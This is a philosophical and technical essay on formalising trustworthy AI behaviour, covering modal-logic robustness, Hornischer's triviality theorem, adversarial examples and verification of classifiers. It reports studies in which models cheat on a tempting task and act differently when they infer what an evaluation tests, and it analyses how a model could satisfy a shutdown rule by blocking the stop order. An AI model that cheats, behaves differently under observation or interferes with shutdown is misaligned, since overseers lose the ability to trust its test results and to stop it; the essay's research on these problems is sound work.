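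In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing calls for research that joins AI with formal methods and asks what a requirement on a learned model should quantify over. In traditional verification, a requirement might quantify over every value of a variable or every run of a program. For a model that people use in the real world, Wing suggests data distributions, which describe what inputs occur and how often. The usual statement M ⊨ P, "model M has property P", then becomes D, M ⊨ P, where D makes the assumptions about the data explicit. The property needs to hold only for distributions that real-world phenomena produce.

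Another of Vandenburgh's examples shows why the distribution matters. Suppose a model reliably labels x-rays of Covid patients "Covid", but also gives that label to x-rays of SARS patients. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, 100 of its 101 "Covid" labels are correct, but in a hospital with 100 patients of each kind, only half are correct. The model would give the same x-ray the same label in both hospitals, so no sentence about its labels for individual x-rays can express this difference in accuracy.

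Wing acknowledges that D is hard to specify because any description of unseen data rests on assumptions, which may be the same ones used to build the model. If they are wrong, the model and the proof both fail. Wing suggests checking the description with separate statistical tools, or starting with one simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it. This at least lets others see and dispute the assumptions. It offers less protection against an attacker, who may choose an input because it is rare.

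### Which inputs are similar

Albarghouthi's requirement counts two images as similar if no pixel differs by more than 0.1. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right changes some pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white, the largest change possible, so the new image does not count as similar, although anyone would read it as the same digit. Vandenburgh makes the same point about x-rays. If a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the situation is nearly the same, but the x-ray may differ greatly pixel by pixel.

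Whether an attack counts as a small change can also depend on the measure of distance. Researchers have changed a model's answer by altering a single pixel. If that pixel changes by more than 0.1, Albarghouthi's limit excludes the attack, whereas a limit on the number of altered pixels would include it. Hornischer lists several commonly used measures and calls the choice between them an open problem. Wing would rather define some changes by the task, such as rotating or darkening an image, than consider changes to arbitrary pixels.

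For language models, Hornischer suggests that prompts are similar when they are synonymous. "How do I stop this program?" and "How do I end this program?" are clearly synonymous. "Can I close this program?" is harder to classify, since it might be a request for a method or for permission. String distance can't settle such cases, so the meaning of □ depends on who judges synonymy.

It is harder still to decide whether a test is similar to the real situation it imitates. Safety tests are useful only if a model that behaves well in them also behaves well outside them. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared models' behaviour in evaluations and in real use at OpenAI, focusing on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models had lower success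 rates in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. One might have expected the opposite, since a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well.

Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents were told. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation was testing had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and real use was also largest in the models whose outputs most often misstated the test's objective.

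*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a different result from a much smaller experiment. Its author, peralice, gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the added line also contains a hint about the benchmark's purpose, the kind of information that mattered in the OpenAI study.

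Let g be "responds correctly to the restriction", and count each test as similar to its real counterpart. Then g → □g requires that an agent which responds correctly in one also does so in the other. If each test had exactly one counterpart, different success rates in the two settings would prove that g → □g fails somewhere. Equal rates would not prove that it holds, since the agent might succeed on different tasks in each setting. The formula also presupposes a decision about which real situations are comparable to a given test, which Hsu and Arnesen made for their study.

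### An order to shut down

Some requirements contain terms that cannot be applied without human judgment. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models. The 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

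The clause on shutdown looks easy to formalise. Let a state be a moment in an agent's work, with everything it has received and done so far. Let c be true when an authorised person has ordered the model to stop, and q when the model stops. The requirement is then

A(c → q),

which means that at every state where someone has given the order, the model stops. There is no need to add □. If c → q is true at every state, it is also true at every similar state. Robustness becomes important when testers have checked only some states and want to know about the others.

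The formula leaves a lot out. Applying c requires knowing who is authorised, and whether "let's leave it there for today" is an order. Applying q requires knowing how quickly the model has to stop. An agent halfway through moving a company's files might do more damage by stopping at once than by finishing the current file.

The formula also permits behaviour that the clause surely forbids. If a model blocks the channel through which the order would arrive, c is never true, and the model satisfies c → q by default. One could add an atom i for "interferes with people's ability to give the order" and require A¬i as well. But someone would then have to decide whether it is interference for the model to argue that the operator should let it continue, or to leave instructions for a second agent to resume the task. Each such question can lead to a further atom, and someone must judge when each atom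 is true.

It is hard to specify that an agent must not work around its rules. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to email customer data, and the agent puts the data on a public web page instead. The agent has obeyed the rule as written but worked around it, and we can only recognise this if we know what the rule was for.

One response is to formalise something narrower. For example, the software that runs the agent could guarantee that no further action takes effect after a digitally signed stop command. This guarantee is precise, and engineers might be able to prove it without relying on the model. But it constrains the surrounding software, whereas Microsoft's clause concerns the model. Wing takes a similar view of properties such as transparency, which may not be formalisable. Laws, policies and social norms can provide the context for a narrower question that logic can answer.

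Trust may not concern behaviour alone. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that a trustworthy agent must act intentionally and take account of the norms that govern it, and that someone must be accountable for what it does. For example, two models might both stop whenever anyone orders them to, one because it accepts the order and the other because it always suspects a test. If they behave the same way in every state, no sentence about their behaviour can distinguish them.

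A small example from Vandenburgh suggests a reply. A model receives two numbers x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to report x. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 exactly when z is greater than 0.5. The computation uses y, which is irrelevant, but the answer is right for all four possible inputs. When we can check every input, it does not seem to matter that the model uses an irrelevant one. But nobody can check every state of an agent, so its reasons for stopping are evidence about the unchecked states. This reply also does not address accountability, which is not a property of the model's behaviour.

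### "Robust" in European law

Legal texts use the word "robust" more broadly than modal logic does. In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission stated that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Hornischer cites this to support the principle that trustworthy behaviour must be robust. But the group meant both technical and social robustness, which covers far more than a model's answers to similar inputs.

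Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Providers may achieve robustness with backup systems, so a company could make its product more robust in the legal sense by adding a second computer that takes over when the first fails, without affecting whether p → □p is valid. The law also leaves open what level is "appropriate", whereas a formula needs a definite similarity relation. These texts support the idea that trust requires some kind of robustness, but don't specify which kind.

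### Leaving trust undefined

Because of these difficulties, Hornischer leaves the set T of trusted behaviours undefined and states only principles that T should satisfy on any reasonable understanding of trust. Mathematicians often work this way. Logicians did too when they studied which laws "necessarily" should obey, before they could analyse it in terms of possible worlds.

The method can give results even when nobody knows what is in T. The principle that trusted behaviour is robust means that φ → □φ is valid for every φ in T. For the original model on the ten-input line, p → □p fails at input 4, so p is not in T. This follows whether trust depends on accuracy, good design or anything else, provided that it requires robustness. But principles of this form can only exclude behaviours from T, so an engineer who has to approve a model needs another way to establish that it deserves trust.

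Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes a more concrete approach, treating trustworthiness as a profile of the capabilities a system must maintain in its context of use and how well it maintains them. A system that predicts credit risk and a medical system would have different profiles. An auditor can examine such a profile, but someone has to draw it up for each context, and a result about one profile may not apply to another. Hornischer leaves out this detail in order to prove a result about all profiles.

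### Knowledge and the stopped clock

Hornischer supports his approach with an analogy from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. He suggests that behaviour is to trustworthy behaviour as belief is to knowledge, so whatever makes a model's answer trustworthy may resemble whatever turns a belief into knowledge.

A belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago. The clock happens to show the right time, and the person has good reason to believe it. But if they had looked a minute earlier, they would have formed a false belief. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who used them in 1963 to argue that knowledge is more than justified true belief.

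Many philosophers think the missing condition is safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong. In Hornischer's more exact version, someone knows p by some method only if p is true in every similar situation where they believe p by that method. The person with the stopped clock fails this condition. Hornischer's counterpart to safety is robustness, and his counterpart to a Gettier case is a network that correctly recognises a stop sign but would give a different answer if an attacker altered the image slightly.

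| Knowledge | AI model |
|---|---|
| Belief | Behaviour, such as answering "stop sign" |
| The belief is true | The answer is correct |
| The belief is justified | The answer results from extensive training |
| The belief is safe | The answer is robust |
| Knowledge | Trustworthy behaviour |

The analogy also gives a reason to leave T undefined. Philosophers have searched for decades for a condition that turns justified true belief into knowledge, and they have not agreed on one. Hornischer expects an exact definition of trustworthy behaviour to be just as hard to find.

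The row on justification is questionable because Vandenburgh's Covid detector also went through training and did well in tests, but it relied on how the patients were positioned. Hornischer acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what justification requires and that the AI counterpart needs more work.

Vandenburgh instead applies epistemology to the *user's* belief, which requires no analogy because users do have beliefs. On this account, a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. High accuracy is not enough. Suppose one company operates 80% of the buses in a city and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company is probably responsible, but a court should not hold it liable on that evidence alone. Vandenburgh compares holding the company liable to believing a model only because it is usually right. Someone who thinks only reliability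 matters could reply that if the Covid detector is accurate enough in real use, the features it relies on don't matter.

### Safe answers and robust answers

Safety and robustness are less alike than they appear in the table. If h is the atom for the truth, the answer "2" is robust when □p is true and safe when □(p → h) is true. A safe answer is therefore correct at every similar state *where the model gives it*. The two models on the ten-input line show that neither condition implies the other.

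| Model and input | Correct answer? | □p | □(p → h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (answers "2" on 0 to 4), at input 4 | Yes | False: it does not answer "2" on 5 | True: it answers "2" on 3 and 4, and both are 2s |
| Laxer model (answers "2" on 0 to 8), at input 5 | Yes | True: it answers "2" on 4, 5 and 6 | False: it answers "2" on 6, which is not a 2 |

This causes a problem for the stop-sign example. Suppose a small change makes the model answer "speed limit". The sign is still a stop sign, so in every similar situation where the model answers "stop sign", it is right. The original answer is therefore safe in the exact sense, but not robust. Hornischer also defines safety more loosely, as not being wrong in similar cases. The model fails that version because "speed limit" is wrong.

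For the answer "2", the looser version can be written □(p ↔ h), meaning that at every similar state the model answers "2" exactly when the image is a 2. If the image is a 2 and small changes never alter that, this is equivalent to □p. So Hornischer's analogy works well for clear images but fails where the truth changes between similar inputs. A perfect model for the line would answer "2" on inputs 0 to 5 and on no others. It would never be wrong, yet p → □p would fail at input 5, so the principle that trusted behaviour is robust would exclude its answer "2" from T. One could defend the principle by saying that nobody should rely on that answer because a small error in recording input 5 might change it, but this is a reason to doubt the recording rather than the model.

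Vandenburgh also denies that knowledge requires resistance to attack. People can be fooled by mules painted to look like zebras, or by a convincing lie, and they still know things by sight and from what others tell them. Such deceptions are usually too remote to count as similar situations, and they matter only where they are likely. For example, a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of fake ones has a true belief, but it is not knowledge because the next barn would probably have deceived them. Whether a model needs to resist attack therefore depends on how likely an attack is where the model is used. A hospital may be able to protect its x-rays by controlling access to them, even if its model could be fooled. Social media companies cannot control what people upload, so Vandenburgh accepts that they may need models that resist attack.

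Hornischer's framework can accommodate this view, because "relevantly similar" may depend on the deployment. An image that only an attacker could produce would count as relevantly similar to a real one on social media but not in the hospital. The same network could then be trustworthy in one deployment and not in the other, even though its weights and its answer to each image are the same. A specification of trusted behaviour would therefore have to describe the deployment as well as the model.

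## Robustness within a fixed distance

Most verification tools use a single number, ε, to settle which inputs are similar. Two inputs count as similar if the distance between them is less than ε, so that

M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if M, s′ ⊨ φ for every input s′ with d(s, s′) < ε.

Here d is a distance measure, and ε is the same for every input. Hornischer uses ε = 0.1 as an example, with the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. Albarghouthi's requirement for digit images instead uses the largest change in any one pixel. On the ten-input line, the distance is the difference between two numbers, and ε = 1.5 makes each input similar to itself and its immediate neighbours, as before.

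This reading works well for local robustness at a single input, but global robustness is much harder to achieve. Hornischer proves that if the inputs form one connected space, a model can be globally robust only for behaviours that it shows on every input or on none.

### Theorem 1

A set of images is path-connected if one can gradually turn any image in it into any other without leaving the set along the way. For example, one might bend the strokes of a 2 little by little until they form a 7, with every image in between looking like something a person could write. Hornischer's Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

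- The inputs form a path-connected set.
- Two inputs are similar when they are closer than a fixed ε > 0.
- φ → □φ is valid for every φ in the trusted set T.

It follows that the model shows each φ in T on all inputs or on none. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the model shows some φ in T on an input s but not on another input s′.
2. A continuous path leads from s to s′. Divide it into steps so short that each point is closer than ε to the next, and call the points s₀, s₁, …, s_N, where s₀ is s and s_N is s′.
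3. The model shows φ at s₀. Since φ → □φ is valid, □φ is true at s₀, so the model shows φ at every input closer than ε, including s₁.
4. The same reasoning leads from s₁ to s₂, and eventually to s_N. The model therefore shows φ at s′, which contradicts the first step.

The path can be divided this way because it is a continuous function γ from the interval [0, 1] to the inputs, and a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous. So there is some δ > 0 such that γ(t) and γ(t′) are closer than ε whenever t and t′ are closer than δ. If N is larger than 1/δ and sᵢ is γ(i/N), then consecutive points sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are closer than ε.

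The path has to be continuous as measured by d. Hornischer's wording is slightly too general because it allows any distance. For example, if d puts any two different images at distance 1 and ε is 0.5, each image is similar only to itself, so every behaviour is globally robust. The straight-line distance and the largest change in any single pixel both avoid this problem.

The chain of inputs can be quite short. If the inputs are all possible greyscale images with 784 pixels, realistic or not, and ε limits the change in any pixel to 0.1, then 11 steps are enough to get from any image to any other. For example, blending a 2 into a 7 in 11 equal steps changes each pixel by at most 1/11, or about 0.091, per step. A smaller ε only makes the chain longer. The proof depends on ε being the same everywhere, because if it could shrink near a decision boundary, the steps could become ever shorter and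 never cross the boundary.

### Along the ten-input line

The ten-input line is not path-connected, since it has nothing between 4 and 5. But Hornischer notes that the proof works for any similarity relation in which a chain of similar inputs links every pair.

Suppose p, "answers 2", were in T. The model answers "2" on input 0, so it must do so robustly and therefore answer "2" on input 1 as well. Repeating this step requires it to answer "2" on inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5. But the model does not answer "2" on input 5, so p cannot be in T. The step from 4 to 5 fails because p → □p is false at 4.

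If the boundary moved so that the model answered "2" up to input 7, the same problem would arise between 7 and 8. A behaviour could occur on any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of inputs, but φ → □φ is valid only for the empty set and the whole line. Likewise, a digit classifier whose ten answers could all be trusted on a connected space would have to give the same answer to every image.

The proof uses only one principle about trust, that trusted behaviour must be robust. Even if T were defined without reference to trust, as the set of all globally robust behaviours, its members would still be trivial. Hornischer's more general theorem does not need the distance or the connected space, but it requires three further principles.

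### Ceasing to feel cold

Hornischer compares the proof with an argument that the philosopher Timothy Williamson published in 2000. Williamson asks whether feeling cold is *luminous*, meaning that whenever people feel cold, they are in a position to know that they do.

Williamson considers someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up very slowly until they feel hot at noon. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever they feel cold, they can know it. Such knowledge needs a reliable basis, so if they can know at dawn that they feel cold, they must also feel cold one millisecond later, when almost nothing has changed. Repeating this step for each millisecond of the morning leads to the false conclusion that they feel cold at noon. Williamson concludes that feeling cold is not luminous.

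The moments correspond to the inputs on the line, and feeling cold corresponds to answering "2". Luminosity corresponds to the principle that trusted behaviour is robust, since both let us infer from a state that it holds securely, and therefore that it also holds at the next moment or input.

But the two arguments are open to different objections. One could reply to Williamson that knowing you feel cold now does not require you to feel cold a millisecond later. The corresponding step in Theorem 1 follows from the definition of □, so a critic has to reject one of the theorem's assumptions. There may also be no exact millisecond at which a person stops feeling cold, but the theorem does not rely on any such vagueness about the model, because anyone can run it on inputs 4 and 5 and see its answer change.

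### Gaps between the inputs

We can avoid the conclusion by denying that the inputs are connected. Hornischer claims only "some intuitive plausibility" for the assumption that they are. If input 5 never occurs, we can delete it from the line. Input 4 is then similar only to itself and to 3, and the model answers "2" on both. So □p is true on inputs 0 to 4, p → □p is valid, and "answers 2" is globally robust without being trivial in the sense of Theorem 1.

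The line has split into two clusters, 0 to 4 and 6 to 9. Two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of similar inputs links them. The proof still works within each cluster, so a globally robust behaviour must occur on all of a cluster's inputs or on none. This leaves four possible sets of inputs on which the behaviour occurs: none, 0 to 4, 6 to 9, and all nine. A developer therefore has to put the decision boundary in a gap. The gap must also be wide enough. With ε = 2.5, inputs 4 and 6 are similar, so p → □p is false at 4 again.

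Some verification methods create clusters deliberately. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, describe two earlier methods that divide the inputs into clusters by their categorical features and compare only inputs in the same cluster. The network must give the same answer for every input in a cluster. This can work for fairness, but not for a classifier that uses only continuous inputs such as pixel values.

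### Whether real classes are separated

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues looked for such gaps in four image datasets. For each training image and each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel. The table gives the smallest distances they found, next to the size of change that researchers typically allow an attacker.

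| Dataset | Typical attack size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. In every dataset, the gap is more than twice the attack size.

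Yang and colleagues also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. This classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. After a change of at most r, an image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class. So accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these datasets.

In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest distance between classes was 0.369 in the photographs of STL10, but only 0.067 in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also argue that separation is not enough for accuracy, because images in the same class can be much further apart than this smallest distance. The training image nearest to a new image therefore often has the wrong label. A robust and accurate classifier may exist even if nobody knows how to train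 it.

The space of possible images can be connected even if a dataset has gaps. Suppose a dataset contains only inputs 1, 3, 7 and 9 from the ten-input line. The nearest inputs with different answers, 3 and 7, are 4 apart, but the full line is connected and a larger sample could fill the gap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and that standard datasets mostly leave out pictures such as dogs that look like cats. They expect close pairs with different answers to be rare, which is reassuring about average performance but doesn't make p → □p valid.

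Their classifier also meets a weaker requirement than global robustness, since it needs to be robust only at the original images. If n is true of exactly those images, the requirement is

(n ∧ p) → □p,

where □ also covers the images an attacker could produce. The chain in Theorem 1 then stops after one step, because the next image may be an altered one, where n is false.

If the altered images must be robust too, the original classes must be at least 3ε apart instead of 2ε, because each class now extends by up to ε and a gap of ε must remain between the extended classes. For ε = 0.031, the required distance is 0.093. CIFAR-10 meets it easily and SVHN barely does, but CIFAR-100 does not. Two of its training images with different labels are so close that the first can be turned into the second in three steps, each changing no pixel by more than about 0.022. A model that labels both correctly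 must assign different labels to the images before and after at least one of those steps.

### True borderline cases

Research on adversarial examples often assumes that classes are separated. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) assumes a minimum distance between classes in its analysis, and acknowledges that this excludes images that could belong to two classes. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) defends the assumption by arguing that researchers choose attack sizes too small to change an image's correct label.

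*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that standard attacks on CIFAR-10 produce some images that no longer fit their original labels. Only three people took part in its human study, so its estimates of human performance are rough.

The correct label for a picture may be uncertain even when the picture is unaltered. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If some pictures are ambiguous, even the best possible classifier will make mistakes. Requiring the same answer throughout a region around each image increases the mistakes, because regions around images from different classes can overlap.

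Zhang and Sun estimate that, for CIFAR-10, this limits certified robust accuracy to 67.49%. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a model provably classifies correctly under any permitted change. The best methods had reached 62.84% by 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017. If the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured held for all possible images, there would be no such limit at the attack sizes they considered. Zhang and Sun's limit is only as reliable as their estimate of how likely each label is for each image.

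Borderline cases can also arise without ambiguity. The correct answer is never in doubt when a model uses a date of birth to decide whether someone is an adult, but the model must give different answers for some dates one day apart. If dates of birth within a week of each other count as similar, no accurate model can be globally robust. Hornischer accepts that triviality may be harmless, or even welcome, when the classes form separate clusters. The objection is that the theorem applies to every task, including those where inputs with different correct answers lie within ε of each other.

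### A third answer

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, also change the requirement near the boundary by letting a classifier give no verdict on some inputs. They call such a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, or at least one gets no verdict.

To build such a model, they start with an ordinary network that gives each label i a score yᵢ. They calculate a number Kᵢ such that changing the input by a distance r changes yᵢ by at most Kᵢ · r. Suppose label j has the highest score. Within a distance ε, its score can fall by at most Kⱼ · ε, while the score of another label i can rise by at most Kᵢ · ε. The new model therefore answers j only if

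yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε for every other label i,

and otherwise gives no verdict. For example, if ε is 0.1 and both K's are 2, the top score must lead by more than 0.4. Whenever the new model gives a verdict, the original network is locally robust at that input.

Using ε/2 in this test is enough to keep inputs with different verdicts more than ε apart. Suppose two inputs within ε of each other got different verdicts. The original network would have to be robust within ε/2 of each, so it would give two different answers to the input halfway between them, which is impossible.

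Let u be the behaviour "gives no verdict". The requirement for each label i is then

pᵢ → □(pᵢ ∨ u).

The model can meet this condition on the ten-input line by giving no verdict on input 5 and keeping its other answers. Input 4 is similar to inputs 3, 4 and 5, where the model answers "2" or gives no verdict. Since p is true at input 4, the proof of Theorem 1 now shows only that p ∨ u is true at input 5. There u is true, so nothing follows about input 6.

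The theorem still holds. The sentence p → □p remains false at 4, because the model does not answer "2" on 5. The principle that trust implies robustness has changed. A trusted answer may now turn into no verdict after a small change, but not into a different answer.

Answering "2" only where the old answer was robust does not restore the original principle. The new model would answer "2" exactly where □p is true, on inputs 0 to 3, and give no verdict on 4 and 5. For this new answer to be globally robust, □p → □□p would have to be valid, but it fails at input 3, which is now the last input answered "2".

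A model that never gives a verdict meets the requirement, so researchers must also measure how often the model gives a correct one. In 2021, a model built by Leino and colleagues gave correct verdicts that met the requirement for 63% of MNIST images, with ε = 1.58 in straight-line distance. An attacker can still make such a model withhold a verdict. In a self-driving car, giving no verdict on a stop sign is better than reading it as a speed limit sign only if the car can then do something safe.

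Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues give a separate reason to allow "I don't know" in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024). They prove that for some collections of arithmetic problems, any AI that always answers, however someone phrases the problem, will be wrong infinitely often. An AI that accepts every phrasing and is never wrong must therefore sometimes decline to answer. This limit comes from what computers can calculate, not from decision boundaries, so wide gaps between the inputs would not remove it.

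### Robustness for confident answers

Instead of adding an answer, one can require robustness only where the model is confident. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues require that if the confidence on an input is above a threshold, every input within ε must get the same label. With c for "the confidence is above the threshold", the requirement is

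(c ∧ pᵢ) → □pᵢ.

In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues argue that this can be too strict. Suppose a model classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. If the user rejects every answer below 80%, the change does no harm. They therefore propose a weaker, symmetric requirement, under which two similar inputs must get the same label only if the model is confident about both:

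(c ∧ pᵢ) → □(c → pᵢ).

This sentence is equivalent to the no-verdict requirement if the user treats every unconfident answer as no verdict, because u is then ¬c and the model's verdict is c ∧ pᵢ.

To compare the two requirements, suppose the model on the ten-input line has these confidences:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | other | other | other | other | other |
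| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the stricter requirement fails at input 4, where the model confidently answers "2" but gives a different answer on 5. The symmetric requirement holds because the model is not confident on 5. With a threshold of 0.85, both requirements hold, but neither requires the answers on 4 and 5 to be robust. In each case, the chain in Theorem 1 breaks at the first input where c is false. As in the no-verdict case, this weakens the principle that trust implies robustness, but the theorem still holds. Even "confidently answers 2" is not globally robust in the original sense, since a small change can remove the confidence.

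The 2026 paper also reports how long its tool takes to prove the two requirements, with a limit of two hours.

| Network | ε | Threshold | Stricter requirement | Symmetric requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier, 80 neurons | 0.001 | 0.8 | No result in time | Proof in 58 s |
| Particle classifier | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proof in 0.7 s | Proof in 38 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 0.001 | 0.6 | No result in time | Proof in 6,914 s |
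| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proof in 182 s | Proof in 146 s |
| Activity recognition from sensors, 500 neurons | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.9 | No result in time | Proof in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proof in 2.5 s | Proof in 7 s |

These results improve on the earlier tool, which proved none of the cases in the table, but the permitted changes are small. The activity network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is half a percent of the range. For collision avoidance, the proof covers only part of the input space, with one input limited to values between 0.6 and 0.68. A higher threshold generally makes the proof faster because it leaves fewer inputs to protect.

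If the threshold is so high that no valid input reaches it, c is false everywhere and the requirement holds trivially. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) describes a search for the lowest threshold at which several small networks become globally robust. For the larger permitted changes on one dataset, Adult, no valid input reached that threshold. Also requiring E(c ∧ pᵢ) for each label i rules this out, because the model must then give each answer confidently for at least one input, though one input per label is still very little to require.

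Both confidence requirements also constrain a model near a boundary. Under the stricter one, every input the model labels confidently must be at least ε from any input with a different label. The symmetric one requires this distance only when the model labels both inputs confidently. If the input space is connected and the model gives more than one label confidently, either requirement forces it to lack confidence on some inputs. That is reasonable for a photograph that could show a cat or a dog, but the model that decides who is an adult would have to lack confidence about some people close to their eighteenth birthday, even though their date of birth settles the question.

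## Four principles about trustworthy behaviour

Hornischer's general theorem, which needs neither a fixed distance nor connected inputs, relies on four principles:

- Factivity: □φ → φ is valid for every behaviour φ. Whatever the model shows robustly, it shows.
- Robustness: φ → □φ is valid for every φ in T. Whenever the model shows a trusted behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: ¬φ → E□¬φ is valid for every φ in T. If a trusted behaviour is ever absent, it is robustly absent somewhere.
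- Moore-closure: if φ is in T, then so is φ ∨ □¬φ, or a sentence equivalent to it. Whoever trusts a behaviour can also trust that no small change will trick the model into it.

Two versions of the running example help test the four principles. The first is the ten-input line, where the model shows p ("answers 2") on inputs 0 to 4. The second is the same line with input 5 removed, which leaves two clusters, 0 to 4 and 6 to 9.

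### Factivity

If □φ means that every similar state shows φ, then Factivity holds as long as every state is similar to itself, which is true on both versions of the line.

Factivity can fail when a state is not related to itself. Suppose a bank's loan model is 93% accurate this month and will be 96% accurate next month. Let φ be "is at least 95% accurate", and count each month as similar only to the month after it. Then □φ is true this month but φ is false. The bank can fix this by also counting each month as similar to itself.

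That fix doesn't help if "robustly" means "with high probability". A model might answer "2" on 99% of the images close to a certain image but "7" on the image itself. Around that image it answers "2" with high probability, yet on the image it does not answer "2" at all. To cover such readings, Hornischer shows that the theorem needs only a weaker form of Factivity, for φ in T:

□◇φ → ◇φ and □φ → ◇φ.

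The first sentence is easier to understand in the equivalent form □¬φ → ◇□¬φ, which means that if the model robustly does not show φ at a state, the same is true at some similar state. The second sentence rules out that the model both robustly shows φ and robustly does not show φ at the same state.

Both sentences follow from Factivity. The first is Factivity for the behaviour ◇φ. For the second, applying Factivity to ¬φ gives □¬φ → ¬φ, and therefore φ → ◇φ. Together with □φ → φ, this yields □φ → ◇φ.

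But even the weaker form can fail. Suppose the bank's model is 93% accurate this month and next, and 96% accurate the month after. If each month is again similar only to the next, □◇φ is true this month but ◇φ is false.

### Robustness

The case for this principle is that nobody should trust an answer that an attacker can easily overturn, and the analogy with knowledge supports it. The principle excludes p from T on the full line but allows p in T without input 5.

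But some small changes should alter the answer. For example, one extra stroke turns a 1 into a 7. If the two images count as similar and the model answers "1" on the first, then p₁ → □p₁ wrongly requires it to answer "1" on the second.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this happens in practice. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models that are too robust still classify it as a 3. They altered MNIST test images, some automatically and some by hand, asked 40 people to label the results, and compared the models' predictions with the new labels.

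One of the models was proven to label at least 87% of the test images correctly, no matter how an attacker changes the pixels by up to 0.4 each. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand within this limit, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but the specification was wrong because it required the original label even for images that people no longer read as the original digit.

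An ordinary network did better in another test, in which the researchers changed about 25 pixels per image. Where this changed the label that people gave, the ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the images, while two of the networks most robust to changes in a few pixels agreed on only 38% and 47%.

These results also bear on the gap of 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured between different digits in MNIST. When Tramèr and colleagues altered images by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, people gave 26% of them a different label. So there are readable images of different digits within 0.3 of each other, although the dataset contains no such pair. Perhaps nobody would naturally write digits like these, and Tramèr and colleagues accept that even an unlimited supply of MNIST-style images might not include them, but this objection is weaker if the model has to face attackers.

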